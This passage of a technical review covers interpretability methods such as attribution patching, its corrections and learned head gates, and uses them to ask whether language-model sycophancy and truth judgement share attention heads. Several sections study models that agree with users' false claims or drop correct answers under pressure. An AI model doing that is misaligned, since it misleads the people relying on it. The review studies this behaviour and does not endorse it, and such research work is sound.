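L(z′) − L(z) = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

In a real model, the right-hand side is only the first term of a Taylor series. Attribution patching uses this term as the head's score. The gradient ∂L/∂z gives the change in L per unit of change in each entry of z, including effects through all later layers. If patching would change z from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 logits. A backward pass from L to the input computes this gradient for every head and token.

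The score resembles direct logit attribution, but it uses the gradient in place of the fixed vector u(Yes) − u(No), so it also includes effects that pass through later heads and MLP blocks. An opinion head can therefore score highly even if its output doesn't point towards any particular answer letter.

The gradient comes from the target run, so the patching direction matters, as it does in ordinary patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compute the gradient on the clean prompt, which estimates the effect of removing a head's signal. They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs. This stops positive and negative effects from cancelling between pairs, but the average no longer shows whether a head promotes or opposes the behaviour.

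### Why an important head can score near zero

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but patching often makes large ones. Suppose an early head E writes a signal that a later head F uses in its query. F divides its attention between two positions. The weight on the first is σ(s), where s is the first position's attention score minus the second's. On the clean prompt s is 8, so F puts 99.97% of its attention on the first position. Inserting E's output from the corrupted prompt lowers s to −2, and the weight falls to 12%. If the logit difference rises linearly by 5 as the weight goes from 0 to 1, patching E lowers it by 4.40.

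The gradient of σ(s) at s = 8 is σ(8) × (1 − σ(8)) = 0.000335. Attribution patching therefore estimates a fall of 10 × 0.000335 × 5 = 0.017, about 260 times too small. The softmax is saturated, so a small change in s has almost no effect on the attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large only after its score has shifted by about log(1/α). In this example, the second position starts with a weight of 0.000335, so its score must shift by about log(1/0.000335) = 8.

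Kramár and colleagues found signs of this problem in Pythia-12B. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that mattered, and for a large share of these, patching substantially changed the attention weights. In other settings, the problem may affect only a small part of the total effect. When *Whose Effect Is It?* patched whole states with all attention weights frozen, 0.90 of the usual effect remained. But an average like this doesn't rule out a large error for a head like E, whose entire effect depends on changing where another head attends.

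A head's gradient estimate can also be wrongly near zero when its direct and indirect effects cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a fifth, the estimate of that effect is −3.0 and the head scores zero. Heads that strongly affect later components are therefore particularly prone to this error.

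### Correcting the estimate

*Integrated gradients.* EAP-IG, or edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, computes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averages the results. The "edges" are connections between components, which the method can score as well as the components themselves. *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts their number at around 10,000 even in GPT-2 small, so testing each one by patching would be slow. Li and Subramani score whole components with

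score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂z at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), for k = 0 to m − 1

where e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They use five steps, so the method needs five backward passes. If s moves evenly along the path in the example, the gradients come from s = −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the estimate is 4.80, close to the true 4.40. The intermediate embeddings correspond to no actual words, so the model may behave unusually on them.

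*Recomputing the softmax.* AtP\*, which Kramár and colleagues propose, replaces a query or key with the one from the other prompt, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and uses the gradient only from that point on. For F's query, this gives the correct answer of 4.40. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two ordinary runs.

The correction covers queries and keys but not the outputs of earlier heads. The estimate for E's output still depends on the near-zero gradient through F's softmax, so it remains about 0.017. A researcher who ranks heads by their outputs would learn from F's query that something upstream matters, but would have to patch the earlier heads to find E.

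To reduce cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. If one layer of a 26-layer model supplies the whole response in the cancellation example, blocking it gives an estimate of 3.0, and the average is 3.0/25 = 0.12. That is still below the true 0.5, but the head no longer looks irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues recommend this step mainly for single prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts and matters less when averaging over many.

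*Relevance patching.* *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes the backward pass. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. They treat the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, treat each activation function as multiplication by a constant, and halve the gradient through products of two signals in an MLP. The method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

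These rules deal with normalisation and MLP blocks, so they do not help with the saturated softmax. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, which leaves E's score at 0.017 if the gradient comes from the clean prompt. Li and Subramani's version treats attention weights as constants, so no gradient passes through them and E's score becomes exactly zero.

| Method | Estimated change in the logit difference from patching E |
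|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | 4.40 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the clean prompt | 0.017 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the corrupted prompt | 5.25 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 4.80 |
| AtP\*, applied to E's output | about 0.017 |
| RelP, no rule for attention | 0.017 |
| RelP, attention weights constant | 0 |

Taking the gradient from the corrupted prompt works well in this example because the softmax is less saturated on that prompt. In other cases the corrupted prompt could be the saturated one, so running the estimate in both directions is a simple check. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. In this example, a second-order term computed only at the clean prompt would raise the estimate to just 0.10, because the curve is almost flat there too.

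### How well the estimates match real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with activation patching on 100 sentences of the "John gave a book to" type. The table shows the correlations for attention outputs. They did not report results for single heads.

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 |
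| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 |

The improvement was larger for MLP outputs, where the correlation in GPT-2 large rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, ordinary attribution patching was already accurate in most models. Qwen2-7B was an exception, and even RelP accounted for only about a third of the variation in its patching results.

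Gradient estimates agreed much better with patching in a test on single heads. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Llama-3.1-70B three solved examples, then asked it to complete patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". They made corrupted prompts by scrambling part of each sequence, which destroyed the pattern. They then patched each of the 5,120 heads with its average output on clean prompts, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared the results with gradient estimates.

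The two sets of effects correlated at r = 0.983, but their rankings correlated at only 0.60. The figures differ because r depends mostly on the few heads with very large effects, while a rank correlation weights all heads equally, including the thousands with effects near zero. The methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. In this model, attribution patching was reliable for choosing the top heads but not for comparing heads further down the list.

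Pinier and colleagues made this comparison on one model and one task, then relied on attribution patching for the rest of their study. Their ablation results support that choice. In all 17 models they tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, removing highly ranked heads did more damage than removing random ones. The difference in average accuracy reached 43 percentage points when they removed 12.5% of the heads.

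The estimates worked well in a 70B model and poorly in Qwen2-7B, but model size alone cannot explain the difference because the tasks, measures of behaviour and patch sizes also differed. Replacing the output of a whole attention layer usually changes the residual stream more than replacing one head's output, so a linear estimate can be less accurate. Kramár and colleagues likewise expect gradient methods to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers.

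They recommend using the estimates as a filter, then patching the top-ranked components to check them. This catches heads whose estimated effects are too high, but not heads the filter missed. To check for those, they repeatedly patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the filter missed. The calculation assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive, which fails when one head can substitute for another.

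### Disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP

Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and RelP to five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, using 1,000 examples per task. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example was 0.36. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and from 0.13 to 0.42 in the two Gemma-2-2B models.

They then built a circuit for each task from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared components by the number in either circuit. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

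These figures are weaker evidence about heads than they seem, because the circuits also include MLP blocks. In Gemma-2-2B, a 24-component EAP-IG selection typically contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and at most four heads. Any two sets of 22 blocks drawn from 26 must share at least 18, so much of the overlap between tasks was unavoidable. Heads made up a larger share of RelP's Gemma circuits. The two methods therefore disagreed partly about whether heads or MLP blocks matter more, so the overlap of 0.23 does not measure how well they agree on which heads matter.

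The methods also estimate somewhat different things. Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to restoring a signal, while EAP-IG averages over the path between the prompts. Their version of RelP also excludes any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend. The rank correlation compares EAP-IG scores with the absolute values of RelP scores, which may have lowered the correlation further. Without single-head patching results for these models and tasks, the disagreement cannot show which method is more accurate.

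### Learning a gate for every head

In causal head gating, Nam and colleagues adjust all heads together. They multiply each head's output z by a gate G between 0 and 1. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. They freeze the model's weights and train only the gates by gradient descent to make a set of target texts as probable as possible.

The method works without contrastive pairs, on any collection of prompts with target texts, including long worked solutions to maths problems. Fitting the gates takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. However, the gates reflect everything the model needs to write those texts, so a head that helps with English grammar or mathematical notation will count as contributing to a maths task.

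A single fit would also be ambiguous. If a head makes no difference to the target text, training has no reason to move its gate, which may end up near 1 simply because it started there. A gate near 1 could therefore belong to an essential head or to an irrelevant one. To tell them apart, Nam and colleagues add a second term to the quantity they minimise:

loss = −Σ log P(target text) − λ Σ log(G / (1 − G))

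with the logarithm in the second sum clipped so that it cannot grow without limit. They first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that point twice. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and gives the values G⁺, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. The push is weak enough that it mainly moves the gates of heads with little effect on the text.

| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
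| Facilitating: removing the head makes the text less probable | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering: removing the head makes the text more probable | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant: removing the head changes little | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

For example, a head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.05 has an irrelevance score of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, while its other two scores are each 0.05. If G⁻ were 0.90 instead, the head would score 0.90 for facilitation and about 0.10 for irrelevance.

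Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about syntax, common sense and mathematics. They started from the G⁺ gates and switched heads on and off in order of each score. Switching off facilitating heads made the target text less probable, switching off interfering heads made it more probable, and switching off irrelevant heads had little effect. This confirms that the scores describe the gated model, but the result is expected because the gates were trained to produce those effects.

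On average, 26% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation on syntax, and 63% scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance. For maths, the figures were 53% and 39%. A plausible reason for the difference is that the maths targets were long solutions that drew on many abilities.

### Many sets of heads are enough

The classes changed considerably when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten fits, but far fewer had the same role in every fit. The table shows the percentage of heads that were facilitating in all ten fits, then the percentage that were facilitating in at least one.

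| Model | Syntax | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 / 72.1 | 3.9 / 56.6 | 38.3 / 81.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 / 67.9 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 24.6 / 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.7 / 72.8 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.3 / 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 / 68.5 | 18.7 / 60.3 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

On the syntax task, about five of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's 672 heads were facilitating in every fit, and about 490 (72.8%) were facilitating in at least one. 56.1% of heads were interfering in at least one fit. Since the two percentages add up to 128.9%, at least 28.9% of the heads must have been facilitating in one fit and interfering in another.

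If every fit had selected the same 26% of heads for syntax, both percentages in that column would be 26. If each fit had selected 26% of heads at random, about 95% of heads would have appeared at least once and almost none every time. The actual results, around 70% and 1%, are closer to the random pattern but don't match it, so some heads are clearly more useful than others, though very few are indispensable.

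Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many different sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation may instead come from the fitting process, which can stop at different solutions and leave weakly relevant gates at arbitrary values. Testing each fitted set on new questions would show how many work equally well. But the results rule out treating the heads from one fit as *the* heads for syntax. A paper that reports a single set should also report how much that set changes across repeated searches.

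The number of stable heads also depends on the task. In mathematics, between 18% and 38% of heads were facilitating in every fit, so the sets overlapped far more than they did for syntax. These experiments did not test sycophancy or refusal, so it is unknown whether either would look more like syntax or mathematics.

Nam and colleagues used patching to identify heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on simple word tasks and on abstract rules such as ABA. They then took each head's highest facilitation score from 10 or 20 gating fits. The heads identified by patching scored significantly higher than the rest. Taking the maximum is a lenient test, since most heads are facilitating in some fit, but it was equally lenient for both groups.

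### Separating instructions from examples

A model can learn what to do from a written instruction or from worked examples in the prompt. To find out whether these abilities use different heads, Nam and colleagues trained one set of gates on both kinds of prompt at once:

contrastive loss = loss on the prompts to retain − loss on the prompts to forget

Minimising this preserves performance on the first kind of prompt while damaging it on the second. The prompts covered six word tasks, including finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating from English to French. One version gave ten worked examples, and the other gave an instruction and one example. The researchers fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

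When the gates suppressed learning from examples, accuracy on the sixth task fell to zero with ten-example prompts but usually stayed well above zero with instructions. Gates could also suppress instruction following selectively. On the plural-forming task, they reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%, while accuracy with examples fell only to 92%. Gates trained to suppress learning from examples were less selective on this task, reducing accuracy from 98% to 0% with examples and from 98% to 21% with instructions.

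Performance on the retained prompts held up in three of the six tasks for instructions and four of the six for examples. Nam and colleagues suggest that the two abilities can be separated at the level of heads, but that some tasks use the same heads to identify the task and to carry it out.

The gates could have disabled heads that handle a long list of question-and-answer pairs instead of heads that infer a task from examples. The two kinds of prompt differ in length and layout, and the loss rewards any change that damages one kind without damaging the other. Testing on a sixth task does not rule out this explanation, because its prompts had the same two layouts. A better control would use ten examples with shuffled answers, which would keep the layout but remove the information about the task.

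### What groups show and what single heads show

Attribution patching scores all heads at once, but each score estimates the effect of changing one head while the others respond normally. Like removing heads one at a time, it therefore gives two heads a score of zero when either is enough on its own. Gates pushed towards 0 could switch off one of the two heads but would have to keep the other. Different fits might keep different heads, and comparing them would show that the model needs one of the two.

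Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, build this kind of redundancy into their definition of a circuit. Their circuit is the smallest set of heads such that, when the whole set is removed, restoring any K of them brings performance back above a threshold. With K = 1, each head in the set can restore performance to that level alone. They applied the method to Gemma-9B with K = 10, searching first for layers whose removal affected performance and then for heads within those layers.

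Checking every subset is not feasible, since even 50 heads have about 10 billion subsets of ten. Chowdhary and colleagues sampled ten subsets in each round of the search, so their claim about "any" ten heads is an extrapolation. Their threshold required recovering only a quarter of the lost performance. They also measured performance by how well a linear classifier could separate correct from incorrect examples in the model's final layer, not by the model's answers.

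A learned gate shows that a head belongs to a set of heads that works, but not what the head contributes or which later component uses its output. Single-head patching measures the head's effect in logits at a particular token, and path patching can trace that effect through later components. Both kinds of patching give the same result when repeated on the same prompts, whereas a gate can change with the random seed.

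Training gates also switches off heads that interfere with the task, so the remaining heads may produce the target text more reliably than the original model does. Gates fitted to sycophantic replies would identify heads that *can* support sycophancy when others are off, which may differ from the heads that cause it in ordinary use. Researchers could patch the selected heads in the unmodified model to see which of them matter there.

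## When two behaviours share a direction

Researchers often score heads for two behaviours and compare the results. When the scores are projections onto behaviour directions, two directions at a small angle to each other produce similar scores regardless of what the heads do. If the same heads score highly for agreeing with a user's mistake and for judging statements false, that does not by itself show that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

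### Why projection scores correlate

Let A and B be unit vectors for two behaviours, at an angle t to each other. B consists of a part along A and a part at right angles to it:

B = cos(t) A + sin(t) e

where e is a unit vector orthogonal to A. Suppose a researcher records each head's write once and projects it onto both directions. Projection is linear, so every head's B score is the same mixture of its A score and its e score:

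B score = cos(t) × (A score) + sin(t) × (e score)

If the A and e scores are uncorrelated across heads and have the same variance, the correlation between the A and B scores is exactly cos(t). The table shows four heads with cos(t) = 0.8, so sin(t) = 0.6.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| e score | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| B score | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

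Multiplying each head's A and B scores and summing the products gives 9 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 16. The squared scores in each row sum to 20, so the correlation is 16/20 = 0.8. Heads 1 and 4 have the largest scores on both directions, but the calculation does not take into account what any head does or which later component uses its output.

When the variances are unequal, the correlation differs from the cosine. For a cosine of 0.8, the correlation is 0.94 if the A scores have twice the standard deviation of the e scores, and 0.55 if the e scores have twice that of the A scores. The correlation depends only on the two directions and on how the head writes are distributed, so it adds no separate evidence of a shared mechanism.

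The derivation assumes that both scores come from the same writes. When each behaviour has its own contrastive pairs, a head has a different Δw (the change in its mean write) for each behaviour, so similar directions no longer guarantee similar scores.

### Directions that the heads help to write

Separate contrasts bring back a problem mentioned earlier, that a behaviour direction d is partly the sum of the very writes it is used to score. Head i's projection is

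projection = (‖Δw(i)‖² + Δw(i) · rest) / ‖d‖

where "rest" is everything the other components contribute to d. The first term is positive for any head whose output changes, whether or not the change has anything to do with the behaviour.

With two behaviours, one such head can create the shared direction and then score highly on it. Suppose head G responds to prompt length, and the longer prompt is on the same side of both contrasts. G's mean write changes by (6, 0, 0) in each contrast. The components specific to the first behaviour add (0, 3, 0), and those specific to the second add (0, 0, 3).

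Suppose two behaviours have directions (6, 3, 0) and (6, 0, 3), where the first coordinate belongs to head G and each of the others belongs to a component specific to one behaviour. The cosine between the directions is 36/45 = 0.8, but it would be zero without G. Head G scores 5.4 on both directions, while each specific component scores 1.3 on its own behaviour's direction.

If a head's own write is subtracted from the direction before the head is scored, the first term disappears and G's score falls to zero on both directions. But if a single head supplied the (0, 3, 0), its score would also fall to zero, because nothing else writes along that coordinate. The corrected score measures how closely a head's write aligns with those of the other components, not how much the behaviour depends on that head.

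### Four combinations of heads and directions

Pandey points out that sharing heads and sharing directions are logically independent. One head can write different vectors in different contexts, and different heads can write the same vector, so two behaviours can share only heads, only directions, both, or neither.

| Heads | Directions | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Similar | One mechanism serves both behaviours, or both contrasts vary the same property or the same answer words |
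| Same | Different | The heads carry different information for each behaviour, or they simply write large vectors on most prompts |
| Different | Similar | Separate routes end in a common signal, such as one that favours "No" |
| Different | Different | The mechanisms are separate up to that layer, though later components may still be common to both |

An artefact can produce any of these combinations. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, for example, 8 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also in the top 15 for judging false statements, but their outputs in the two cases had an average cosine similarity of only 0.06. Pandey attributes this to the unusually large outputs of the model's first layer and excludes the model from the head-by-head analysis.

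Different directions can also have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares types of refusal using sparse autoencoders, which represent each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The types share a core of features and also have their own, which helps explain why steering along their different directions gives similar results.

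*Refusal and sycophancy under LlamaScope* reports that refusal and sycophancy share no features in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, the autoencoder was trained on the base model, and the comparison left out interactions between layers. The result also doesn't show whether the two behaviours share heads, since behaviours with no features in common could still rely on the same ones.

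### Sycophancy and false statements in twelve models

Pandey's study is the main test of whether two behaviours use the same heads. In the sycophancy prompts, a user makes a claim and then asks "Am I correct?", and the study contrasts wrong claims with right ones. In the other prompts, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false, and the study contrasts false statements with true ones. Pandey calls this task "factual lying", although the model is judging statements rather than making them.

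For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by write norm and took the top K, where K is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. Two random lists of that length would share about one head. In twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the lists for the two tasks shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. The table covers the models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The cosines compare what each of the top 20 heads writes in the two tasks.

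| Model | Top heads shared with judging false statements | Top heads shared with instructed lying | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 of 19 | not tested | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 of 32 | 11 of 32 | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 of 26 | 7 of 26 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 of 32 | not tested | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 34 | 25 of 34 | 0.43 |

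In the six models with cosine measurements, the mean cosine ranged from 0.43 to 0.81. Gemma-2-2B was the only model in which all of the top 20 heads exceeded 0.5. Each of the other five had at least one top-20 head with a negative cosine, meaning that the head wrote in somewhat opposite directions for the two tasks.

The cosines between the whole residual-stream directions were similar, from 0.44 to 0.73. Shuffling the labels produced cosines with a 95th percentile of 0.30 to 0.50, so the baseline for comparison should not be zero. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.44 is only slightly above its baseline of 0.38.

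Pandey then varied the comparison task in Gemma-2-2B. A different factual task that still required a judgement of correctness also shared 13 of its top 15 heads with sycophancy. When the task no longer required that judgement, the overlap fell to 5. This is good evidence that the overlap depends on something the correctness tasks have in common, not just on heads that respond to every prompt.

Activation patching gave similar results in two of the three small models Pandey tested. The two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Three is more than the 0.2 expected by chance but much less than the 21 of 32 found by write norm, and patching measures more directly what the model's answer depends on.

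Path patching in Gemma-2-2B measured the effects of 275 routes, each from head to head or from head to output. These effects correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and judging false statements. When instructed lying was included as a third task, the correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996 over 216 routes. In Phi-4, the correlations ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

In the experiment that opened this report, silencing the 13 heads common to both lists made Gemma-2-2B far more sycophantic but left its accuracy at judging statements at about 70%. The logit difference moved by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for random heads whose slices of the output matrix W_O had the same norm. In Mistral-7B the gap was small, 0.45 against 0.31. Also, the vectors that heads write can still differ when their W_O norms match, because those vectors also depend on z.

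### What the overlap could mean

Pandey's overlap is a real property of the model's responses to these two sets of prompts. The cosine derivation does not explain it. Write norm is not a projection, and each task had its own contrast, so similar directions did not force the lists to overlap.

But both sets vary whether a claim is correct, and the right answer changes with it. A false claim calls for "No" in one task and "False" in the other. A head could therefore make both lists because it carries a judgement about the claim, or because it helps produce a negative answer whatever the reason, which would make it a shared answer readout. Chen and colleagues' objection, that Pandey's heads track truthfulness and not the user's opinion, concerns the first possibility.

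Some of Pandey's own results are consistent with a readout. When Pandey applied the unembedding matrix to the shared direction in Gemma, one end favoured words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured "yup", "agreed" and "yes". This pattern fits a direction for rejecting or endorsing a claim, but it also fits a direction for saying no or yes.

Qwen3-8B provides some evidence for a judgement of correctness instead. It agreed even with wrong claims, so its final answer hardly varied between the two sides of the sycophancy contrast, yet 25 of its top 34 heads were the same for both tasks. This is not conclusive, because the logits could still have shifted towards "No" on wrong claims without changing the answer.

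In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attend mostly to punctuation, special tokens and the words "Am" and "correct", whether the user is right or wrong. Pandey infers that the value vectors at those tokens already contain the judgement of whether the user is right. If so, earlier components work out that the claim is wrong, and the shared heads only pass the result along.

The silencing result is harder to reconcile with one mechanism for both tasks. If the model needed the 13 heads to judge statements, silencing them should have pushed accuracy towards 50%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. If so, a high write norm on the true-or-false task did not identify heads that the task requires. Self-repair might have hidden their role, but the experiment gives no direct evidence of it.

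Results from other models complicate the interpretation further. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy barely changed when Pandey silenced the shared heads (68.5% before, 67.5% after). Qwen3-8B scored 50% both times, the rate expected from guessing on equal numbers of true and false statements, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Silencing the shared heads also lowered Qwen3-8B's agreement with false claims by 61 percentage points, whereas it raised agreement in Gemma. If the heads only carried a warning that the user is wrong, silencing them should have raised agreement in both models.

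The route correlations cannot settle the question either. They include direct routes from heads to the output, where a common answer readout would appear. Each of the 216 routes in the three-way comparison also belongs to all three circuits, so the correlation describes only the part already known to overlap. The correlation was near 1 even though sycophancy and instructed lying share only 6 of their top 15 heads.

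Those 6 heads are 5.5 times the number expected by chance. Pandey's unrelated control tasks, on sentiment and topic, gave 4 to 7 times chance. So instructed lying in Gemma-2-2B overlaps with sycophancy no more than an unrelated task might. In Qwen3-8B the overlap was 25 times chance, so the result seems to depend on the model.

#### Agreement on matters of opinion

Pandey also tested agreement with contested opinions that have no correct answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In every model tested, the direction for opinion agreement had a cosine below 0.14 with the direction for factual correctness. Many of the same heads still ranked highly for all three tasks. Pandey puts the three-way overlap at 51 to 1,755 times chance across five models, and concludes that the heads write task-specific content instead of a single truth direction.

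The figure of 51 comes from Gemma-2-2B, where four heads appear on all three lists. It is the ratio of those four to the overlap expected from three independent random lists, but the first two lists already had 13 heads in common. A random third list of 15 would include 0.94 of those 13 on average, so four is about 4.3 times chance, again close to the level of unrelated tasks. Qwen3-8B gives much stronger evidence, since 23 of the 25 heads common to the first two tasks were also on the opinion list, compared with 0.7 expected by chance.

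The low cosine is compatible with a yes-or-no readout, even though opinion prompts also invite agreement or disagreement. Gemma-2-2B agreed with roughly 93% to 95% of the opinions and Qwen3-8B with all of them, so a signal for the final answer would differ little between the two sides and would mostly cancel. Silencing the common heads had small effects on opinion agreement, whose direction varied by model, so Pandey claims no consistent role for them in that behaviour.

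### Studies that found separate directions

Genadi and colleagues compared truthfulness and sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B, using a direction for truthful answers from earlier research, and concluded that the two are largely distinct. The truthfulness and sycophancy probes at individual heads had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, and their top 32 heads overlapped by 32%. Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but did not stop the model from abandoning correct answers under pressure. Steering away from sycophancy made the model abandon them less often.

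The minus sign is expected because one probe points towards truthful answers and the other towards giving in, so it means that giving in and being untruthful have a weak positive relation. The different steering effects are better evidence that the two behaviours are separate, since they are changes in what the model does.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. They then tested the probes on "sycophantic lying", in which a user claims expertise and suggests an answer, and the model abandons its original answer for the user's. In Llama-3.3-70B the probes were barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.55 (chance is 0.5).

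A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including sycophantic lying. So there is a direction common to every kind of falsehood, even though probes trained on one kind fail to find it. The researchers conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

They also found that ordinary cosines are a poor guide to whether one probe will work on another's data. Cosines explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A corrected version explained 98%:

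corrected cosine = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The correction gives little weight to dimensions where the activations barely vary. If Σ is instead the covariance of the head writes across heads, the same formula gives the correlation between two sets of projection scores. This is why that correlation differs from cos(t) when the variances are unequal.

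#### Two signals that look like two mechanisms

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, where the user is right, and with praise of the user. It does not test a truth direction itself. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both throughout.

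Steering was selective too. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 7.1 percentage points, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 0.55. In Qwen3-4B, the figures were 10.4 and 1.5. The researchers conclude that the behaviours are functionally independent.

These results could also come from two general signals, with no mechanism specific to sycophancy. Suppose the residual stream contains one signal, g, for agreeing with the user and another at right angles to it, k, for giving the correct answer. Sycophantic agreement then has the direction g − k, and genuine agreement has g + k. Their cosine is

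(‖g‖² − ‖k‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖k‖²)

In early layers, before the model has computed the answer, k is close to zero and the cosine is 1. When k reaches 93% of g's length, the cosine is 0.07.

The same two signals would make steering selective. Adding g − k favours both agreement and wrong answers. These effects both push the model to agree with a false claim, but they oppose each other on a true claim, where agreeing is correct, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test this account, but it shows that a low cosine, even with selective steering, does not establish separate mechanisms. The account would also fit Pandey's contrast between wrong and right claims, which mainly varies k.

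#### Pandey's reply

Pandey replies to Ying and colleagues that a probe fitted to the whole residual stream also learns features specific to its task, so its weights can look unrelated to another probe's even when the tasks share a signal. Ying and colleagues' own results support this point, because ordinary cosines performed poorly in them. Pandey also reports that probes trained on sycophancy could detect false statements, with areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.85 in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

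This does not show that restricting a probe to a shared subspace solves the problem. Pandey describes the successful probes as logistic regressions on residual-stream activations, the same kind of probe that, according to the reply, caused the earlier failures.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies labelled their data differently. Pandey trained the sycophancy probe on activations from before the reply, labelled by whether the user's claim was wrong, regardless of whether the model gave in. Ying and colleagues used activations from during the reply, labelled by whether that reply departed from the model's original answer. Both results could be right, because a model might represent "this claim is false" in much the same way in Pandey's two tasks but represent giving in to the user quite differently.

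Pandey replies to Genadi and colleagues that their prompts for truth and sycophancy had different formats, while Pandey used identical templates for both tasks. Pandey did use the same template on the two sides of each contrast, but the templates differed between tasks. One ended in "Am I correct?" and the other opened with "Is the following true or false".

### Tests that separate a shared direction from a shared mechanism

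One approach is to remove the common direction and score the heads again. That direction should come from a third set of prompts that shares only the suspected confound with the two behaviours. In the example with head G, prompts that differ only in length would yield the direction (1, 0, 0), and removing it from both behaviour directions reduces their cosine from 0.8 to 0. Removing A from B does not work, because in the four-head example it leaves only the e scores, which have zero correlation with the A scores by construction, whatever the mechanism.

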